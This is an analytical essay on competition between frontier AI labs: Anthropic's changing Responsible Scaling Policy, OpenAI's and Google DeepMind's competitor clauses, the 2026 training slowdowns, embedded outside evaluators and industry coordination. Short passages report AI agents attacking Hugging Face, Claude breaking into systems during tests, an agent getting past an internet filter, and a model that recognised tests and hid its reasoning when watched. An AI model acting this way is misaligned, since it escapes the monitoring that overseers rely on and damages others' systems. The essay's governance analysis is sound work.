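A richer lab can afford to be more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that capability research can increase a reasonable developer's safety budget. But labs don't always put extra resources towards safety. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the size of the market. In a large enough market, firms race even though they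 expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Governments could give careful labs an advantage by subsidising them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that such subsidies don't reliably improve safety unless the favoured labs are much more careful than their competitors. After the break-ins of 2026, officials would find it hard to say which labs are that careful.

Export controls on chips might lengthen the American lead over China, but they don't widen the gaps between American labs. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, it could delay only two months before losing its lead, even if the best Chinese lab were three years behind. Export controls therefore provide more time for safety mainly if the American labs slow down together. They could also make China the laggard in a Subversion race, which would give it more reason to gamble.

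AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead of the same length matter much more. In Gan's model, a lab needs about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and only three more to make the rest. A rival three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished, though the same gap would have meant little at the start. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months. If so, a lab with a short lead should save most of it for the end.

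The leader might also pull further ahead, because it can use its best model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. This advantage and the risk that rivals will copy the model both give the leader a reason to keep it secret.

But secrecy makes it harder for labs to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh consider labs whose new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a lab that breaks a shared limit can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. When the danger is moderate, the labs keep to the limit only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is high enough, they keep to it however long the delay is, because breaking it isn't worth the risk.

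### Models that nobody outside has seen

Epoch's index and similar rankings mostly compare models that labs have released, so they can be wrong about who is ahead and by how much. The first version of Claude, which Anthropic held back in 2022, would not have appeared in a public ranking that year.

Suppose one lab finishes a model in April and releases it in June, while a second lab finishes a slightly better model in February but tests it until July. The rankings would show the first lab leading in June and the second overtaking it in July, even though the second was ahead all along. Outsiders would not notice that the second lab had used several months of its lead for testing.

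Unreleased models can also make a lead look longer than it is. If the leading lab releases its models immediately and its rival waits three months, a three-month lead in the rankings may be no lead. The leader can't easily tell either, so it has to decide how long it can spend on safety without knowing what its rivals have already built.

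## Whether a lab's own promises survive competition

A lab can try to make that decision in advance by publicly promising what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 and dropped its central part in February 2026, citing competition. Later that year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back work that their rivals were free to continue.

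### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The original Responsible Scaling Policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready for each higher level. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes two of them. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable or no more detailed than the results of a web search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge.

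Anthropic wrote that its safety system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This promise was about absolute risk, because it applied whatever other labs were doing.

The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, which took nearly a week and showed that the model was less powerful than the team had feared. Infobae, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says Amodei found the delay "painful". The policy delayed the release, but the episode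 doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the team's fears.

### How the promise changed

This table lists the changes that matter most here, mostly from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider exception for careless rivals |
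| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds, but no promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause alone; new public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reminder that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside review |
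| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated research; fewer staff see fully unredacted reports |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. That describes the 2024 policy better than the 2023 one, because an ordinary careless competitor would not have triggered the earlier exception. Anthropic put the wider exception in a footnote, and many people continued to think that its commitments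 were binding.

The timing of the May 2025 change looks bad. Anthropic exempted itself from protecting models against sophisticated insiders, and later that month announced that it was activating ASL-3 protections for the first time. It said the main danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal it. That may well be right, but a company's reason for lowering a standard is easier to believe when the company gives it long before the standard applies.

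Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) went much further by separating what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if AI could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on the threat. The company recommends that the industry also protect models well enough to stop such a team from stealing them, but it does not promise to do this alone.

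Anthropic said the change responded to a collective action problem. If a careful lab paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

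In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. It doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments, but it has met at least one early. In February 2026 it set a goal for January 2027 of finding ways past its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met the goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A goal can therefore motivate a company without a threat to stop work behind it, but Anthropic could reach this one by hiring people and building tools, without giving up any releases.

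### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances. An appendix to the policy has three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
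| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' level of safety | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

If Anthropic is three months ahead, its commitment for when it leads gives the world about three months of extra care. Its commitment to match careful competitors suits a lab in an assurance game, but it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. If there are four, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 66 per cent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they are, which is hard to get because labs keep much of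 their safety work secret.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. People worry about this case most, and it resembles the race that Epoch's rankings show. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

Both promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if training normally became 9 times more effective each year, it would have to become 81 times more effective in a year.

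Anthropic may be close to that threshold. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which concerns a broader set of abilities and a different baseline. But in November the company activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That article is a secondhand account of a Financial Times story, on a Swedish site that uses AI to write its articles, so it deserves some caution.

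### Going ahead because others will

Anthropic has also set rules for using marginal risk as a reason to continue. They apply if the company decides that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but wants to continue partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway. In its Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

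Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

This improves on letting one executive decide that a rival would do worse. Directors might hesitate to sign a report admitting that the company's product is dangerous, and journalists and lawmakers could quote the public version. But Anthropic first judges whether the risk is high, and if it decides that the risk is low, the directors have nothing extra to approve. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review at other times.

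### Was Anthropic right to change its promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year and denies that it was a reaction to any sudden danger. He says the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but possible. For example, it got many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on making models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

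Many people took the next levels to require protection against theft by governments, which Karnofsky did not think Anthropic could achieve within a couple of years without stopping or drastically slowing its work. Staff could therefore badly damage the company by deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were not dangerous enough to cross it, although he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

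Karnofsky also expects a long period in which a lab can neither show that its models are safe nor convince outsiders that they are dangerous. A lab's decision to pause during that period might not lead to any laws. He thought it was better to change the policy early and explain why than to abandon it at the last moment, which might lead other companies to conclude that they could drop any inconvenient promise.

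He is not a neutral judge, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president. But Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change, came to agree with much of his case. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

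Williams and Freund still worry that a lab that publishes a report admitting to an unacceptable risk and then releases the model will cause less alarm than a pause would have. They also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. By the time of the change, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could easily have made regardless of competition, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. They also thought that a company blaming a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since answered much of that complaint with his proposals for a federal law.

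Critics think Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was about to matter. It had required little while models were weak, and when Anthropic dropped it, the company's leaders thought they might reach the next thresholds within about two years. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but says the change broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also points out that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so if it does less itself, it isn't doing enough by its own account.

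Another objection is that a lab is careful only as long as it acts carefully. If it relaxes its rules to keep up with a careless rival, it becomes more like that rival, and its good reputation is a weaker reason to want it to stay in the race. Defenders can answer that a lab may drop one burdensome promise and still be much more careful than its rival. Anthropic, for example, kept its existing protections when it changed the policy.

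Karnofsky's account of the pressure on staff is a good reason to avoid promises that nobody can keep. It also supports the critics' main point, because it shows that a strict voluntary promise may distort a lab's judgment before the lab has to pause. If the same company decides whether it has crossed a line and bears the consequences of crossing it, rewriting the promise can reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

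The law does little to stop a lab from rewriting its own promises. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can change its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives a reason. At Anthropic, the company's own board must approve changes to its safety policy and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the most generous promise about a competitor, which was to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead. The terms were vague from the start, since the project also had to be "value-aligned" and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

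The promise makes most sense if one project is clearly ahead. When several labs are within weeks of one another, each can believe it is as close to AGI as anyone else, so none has to give way.

OpenAI has since described a different kind of cooperation in *our principles*. It expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. This would be useful even in a close race, because nobody has to work out who is winning. But OpenAI doesn't promise to cooperate, and it says its principles may change, though it also says it will be open about when and why.

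In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the other lab has done, announce its own change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Rodriguez paraphrases the clause more broadly, as an admission that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well.

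That last condition limits when the clause applies. Suppose a rival has released an equally capable model that readily helps computer criminals. OpenAI could relax its own refusals on computer crime without helping criminals much, because they already have the other model. But relaxing precautions against loss of control would add to the risk the rival already poses. Suppose the rival has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system, and OpenAI has an independent 1 per cent chance. If OpenAI relaxed its precautions until its own chance was 9 per cent, it would still be more careful than its rival, but the chance that at least one of them loses control would rise from 10.9 per cent to 18.1 per cent. The clause can therefore justify weaker safeguards against some kinds of misuse, but rarely against loss of control.

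Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant labs adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. This condition lacked the protections that OpenAI attached to its clause. Anthropic's change a year later was less of a break with the industry than it appeared, because all three companies had by then written that competition might affect how careful they would be.

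### What the labs held back in 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect a policy like Anthropic's to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. Over the next nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic announced five slowdowns. Reinforcement learning, which appears in the table, is training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results.

| Date announced | What the lab held back | For how long | What prompted it |
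|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
| 31 August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks for the training | Followed break-ins by Claude during tests |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent got past an internet filter on 20 September |
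| 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Worrying behaviour in internal tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident |

OpenAI may have paused in August partly to follow its own rules. Earlier that month it had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Rodriguez calls the decision to pause expensive and admirable. But she also says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The model often recognised tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. A pause of a few weeks gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but not to solve that problem.

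The shelved release looks like a bigger sacrifice, because GPT-6.1 Astra was a product OpenAI had planned to sell within weeks. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. By November, however, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. If the newer model fixed the fault, holding back the earlier one worked as it should. But OpenAI went without a new flagship for a couple of months at most.

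Four of the five slowdowns followed an incident or a worrying test result. A lab that cared only about revenue might also have slowed down in those circumstances, so it is hard to attribute these four slowdowns to the labs' promises.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Amodei said its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and with American labs so close together, none of the commitments in the appendix seems to have required it. The delay therefore shows that a lab may do more than it has promised, but it isn't evidence that a lab will keep a promise it has come to regret.

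### Would a longer pause hold?

Neither company has published how much money its slowdowns cost. Amodei calls the six weeks a significant concession, but Anthropic's investors did not seem worried. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. That is reassuring about short delays, because chief executives are less willing to slow down if they expect shareholders to punish them for it. But a single day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have liked Amodei's plan for regulation or thought six weeks was too short to matter.

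A lab is more likely to keep a promise to pause if the pause is short. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that waiting costs a lab $500 million a month in lost business, and that breaking its promise would cost it $2 billion because some staff would leave and customers would trust it less. A six-week wait would cost about $700 million, so the lab would keep its word. A year's wait would cost $6 billion, so a lab that cared only about money would break its promise, as it would for any wait longer than four months. A lab that also cared about preventing a disaster would hold out for longer, but the pressure to break its promise would still grow.

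Labs may also lose more by waiting than they used to. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work. She argues that a lab that paused for a month might fall several months behind a rival whose AI could do all of its research. If the monthly cost in the example tripled, waiting six weeks would cost $2.1 billion, slightly more than breaking the promise. METR's estimate implies something similar about Anthropic. At twice last year's pace, the company loses about as much progress on well-specified tasks by waiting six weeks as it would have lost in 12 weeks a year earlier. But faster progress is also a reason to slow down, because it leaves less time to notice a problem.

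The closest thing to a long test of a lab's restraint came before the current race, when Anthropic held back the first version of Claude. That restraint lasted only while no other lab had released a comparable model. None of the slowdowns of 2026 shows that a lab would keep a finished model off the market for six months while a rival sold one just as good.

Anthropic faces a somewhat harder decision in January 2027, when the six weeks end. If Amodei extends the delay, newer models from OpenAI and Google may already be on sale by then.

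## Whether one lab's practices spread to its rivals

A longer delay would do much more good if OpenAI or Google waited too. The case for a careful lab in the lead depends heavily on its choices influencing its rivals, so it matters how often rivals have copied Anthropic, and why.

Copying is hard to prove. Suppose a café starts charging 20 pence for a paper cup, and a few months later the café across the road does the same. The second café may have copied the first, but if the council had just announced a tax on paper cups, it would probably have started charging anyway. And if the second café puts up a sign about the charge but never collects it, it has copied the stated policy without adopting the practice.

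The best evidence that one lab influenced a rival would be that the rival adopted a practice after the first lab did, had no other strong reason to adopt it, and then followed the practice.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published a trial version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The similarity between the frameworks is better evidence of copying than their dates. All three labs set danger levels in advance and attached safeguards to them, whereas a company that only wanted to reassure people could have published a page of principles.

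But the labs had other reasons to write safety policies. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among seven companies that made voluntary safety promises to the White House. That autumn the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI described its planned framework in October, about five weeks after Anthropic's came out, so it had probably begun work before it saw Anthropic's finished version. The idea was also not Anthropic's alone, since METR, then called ARC Evals, was encouraging labs to adopt such policies in 2023.

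Government pressure better explains why the later adopters published safety frameworks. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Meta had 16 months to copy Anthropic but didn't publish a framework until about a week before the Paris deadline, and xAI published a draft as the Paris summit opened.

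How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on what would have happened without its example. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for the Paris deadline, Anthropic's example brought OpenAI's framework forward by at most 14 months. If the governments in Seoul asked for frameworks because Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that a company could write one, the example had a much larger effect, since it also helped to produce Meta's and xAI's frameworks.

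Anthropic may have had its widest influence through lawmakers. Williams and Freund describe the labs' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. A large developer covered by SB 53 must publish a framework and follow it, even if it doesn't care what recruits think of its safety record and would never have copied Anthropic by choice. This route is slow, since California's law came into force more than two years after Anthropic's framework.

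### From paper to practice

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public sources and from a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas and decided for themselves how much each one mattered. The institute averaged their grades into an overall score, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

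| Company | Signed Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
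| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

Mistral and Z.ai had signed in Seoul but still had no framework 16 months after the deadline. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the index does not suit its approach to developing models, which anyone can download and modify. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but Mistral's promise to publish a framework did not depend on the index.

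A published framework may also change very little. xAI has one but scored lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as mostly in operation and the other three as in progress. For Anthropic, it relied on the company's own survey answer.

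The institute admits that it can't independently check what companies tell it. It also isn't neutral, because it campaigns against superintelligence and chose the panel, though the experts did the grading. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is large enough that it would remain after correcting for considerable bias, but the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI might not.

The index mostly grades safety practices rather than whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight promises, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. For the promise to keep model weights secure, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them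 may guard their weights well without describing how, so the scores partly measure openness. But outsiders can't rely on a promise if they can't tell whether the company has kept it.

### A practice without a deadline

Publishing the principles meant to guide a model's behavior is a clearer test of whether practices spread, because no summit set a date for it. In May 2023 Anthropic published the "constitution" it uses to train Claude, which then had 58 principles. A year later OpenAI published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Meta has promised to publish a similar document. By June 2026 the other six companies in the index, including Google DeepMind, had published nothing detailed of this kind.

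Publishing such a document is easy for a lab that already uses one in training. If pressure from recruits and customers spread easy practices quickly, more than one of Anthropic's eight rivals should have adopted this one in three years. OpenAI also had another reason to publish, since customers want to know why a chatbot has refused a request. This is only one practice, and labs may worry that a public rulebook will help people get around the rules. Still, the limited adoption suggests that the market forces Amodei describes are weaker than his recruiting stories imply, at least when no government is pushing in the same direction.

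### The promise of embedded evaluators

Labs were giving outsiders some access well before Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside them. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of a pilot risk report. That November, OpenAI described its use of outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

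Outsiders had also been asking for more access. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, launched an auditing institute called AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), 47 co-authors argued in AVERI's founding paper that credible audits depend on deep access. In May Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, pointed out that one of the main ways to detect when a model recognises a test is to read its reasoning, which outsiders can do only if the lab lets them.

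After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI went further in August and let the investigators from METR and Redwood Research work at the company for six days. Amodei drew on this emergency measure by a rival in his September essay. He proposed making such access permanent and letting the evaluators report incidents, check a lab's safety practices and examine how it trained its models.

He published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman had agreed that labs needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. Altman also pledged that day that OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators.

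The timing was probably not a coincidence. Even if OpenAI had been certain to make such a promise within the next 100 days, with every day equally likely, there was only a 1 per cent chance that it would pick the same day as Amodei. But if OpenAI would have made the promise in that period anyway, Amodei only brought it forward by about 50 days on average.

OpenAI had other reasons to promise something that week. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay, with public support from some of the staff who stayed. Berkowitz adds that the midterm elections were 51 days away, that members of Congress had noticed that cracking down on AI could win votes, and that restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. But none of these pressures required embedded evaluators in particular. Amodei's influence is clearest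 on this point, because he gave rivals already under pressure something specific to agree to.

Other labs agreed to less. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Neither remark committed a lab to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Google DeepMind staff have also described a different outside test, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. Hiding the questions makes it harder for a lab to prepare its model, but the test doesn't show outsiders how the lab behaves.

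UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his own. They are similar, but an outside auditor might see only the documents a company hands over, while an embedded one can ask engineers what those documents mean.

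### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic took 33 days to let in an independent evaluator, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would have employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge.

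| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Office space, company laptops and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Material selected for each agreed study; no access to Slack |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI limits whom they can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | Varies by group; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
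| Checking the lab against its own safety commitments | Included | Not the subject of any of the four studies |

METR's access has limits too. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's six staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

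Anthropic seems to have needed some pressure to offer these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. A source quoted by CNA said Anthropic had become more flexible in the talks by then. Evaluators that can refuse a lab's terms may therefore influence the standard as much as the lab that first promises to meet it.

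Anthropic has given its other evaluators less independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, needs permission to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a joint business group with the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, some evaluators wrote an open letter arguing that nobody should be embedded in a lab while doing other major business with it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but their joint business still gives it a reason to please the company.

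OpenAI's four evaluators have narrower jobs:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't tell the public what it learns about models that stay inside the company.
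- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say such conditions make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access, and that no colleague he asked had a good explanation for why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three are not neutral, having just been fired, but all had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so they knew what useful access looks like.

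OpenAI has somewhat loosened its control over what outside evaluators publish since June, when its staff had to approve METR's text. It can now ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unflattering. The new agreements are pilots, and OpenAI plans a second, broader study with Transluce in early 2027. Amodei's example may have contributed to these changes, but the access so far is much weaker than what he proposed.

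OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. This complicates the idea that government pressure helps good practices spread. If a government asks for less than the leading lab is already doing, other labs can promise to meet that lower standard instead.

### Looser practices

Anthropic's example could also lower its rivals' standards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

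The dates fit that complaint only partly. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added conditions about competitors in early 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its promise. They may have been following the wider exception that Anthropic adopted in October 2024. But doubts about whether Anthropic's good example caused its rivals to write frameworks apply equally here, because every lab in a close race has its own reason to want an exception.

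Military work shows a similar pattern. Between 2024 and 2026 all four companies reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, and government contracts are enough to explain why. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. At least one rival, xAI, did not follow its example and has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints".

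Looser practices probably spread more easily than strict ones, because they save money. A lab that wants to drop a burdensome promise needs only an excuse, and it has a good one if it can say that even Anthropic did the same. Anthropic meant its new risk reports to make up for some of what it had dropped, but Williams and Freund noted in March that no other frontier company was explaining its decisions to go ahead in the same structured way.

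### How far one lab can set a norm

Anthropic's record supports a modest version of Amodei's claim. The company has twice turned a vague demand for safety into something specific that other labs, and then governments, could ask for or agree to. It has had much less control over what its rivals did after agreeing. Neither case shows a rival making a large commercial sacrifice because Anthropic had made one first, and neither proves that rivals would have behaved differently without Anthropic, since governments and public incidents were also pushing them.

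Embedded evaluators may become a legal requirement, as safety frameworks already have. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Two competing bills would rely on independent organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so for a while labs would still decide how much access to give evaluators.

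The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so a lab meeting that deadline will be little evidence of Anthropic's influence. It would be better evidence if Google or Meta gave METR the kind of access it has at Anthropic, because no government has yet required that.

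## Whether rival labs can coordinate

Rival labs can agree on good practices instead of waiting for one another to copy them. They already do this for some tests and warnings. Agreeing to slow down is much harder, because it may break competition law and each lab would need to know that the others were keeping to the deal.

### What labs already do together

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Forum funds independent safety research and that in March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members voluntarily share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether, or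 how soon, a member that discovers a dangerous flaw warns the others.

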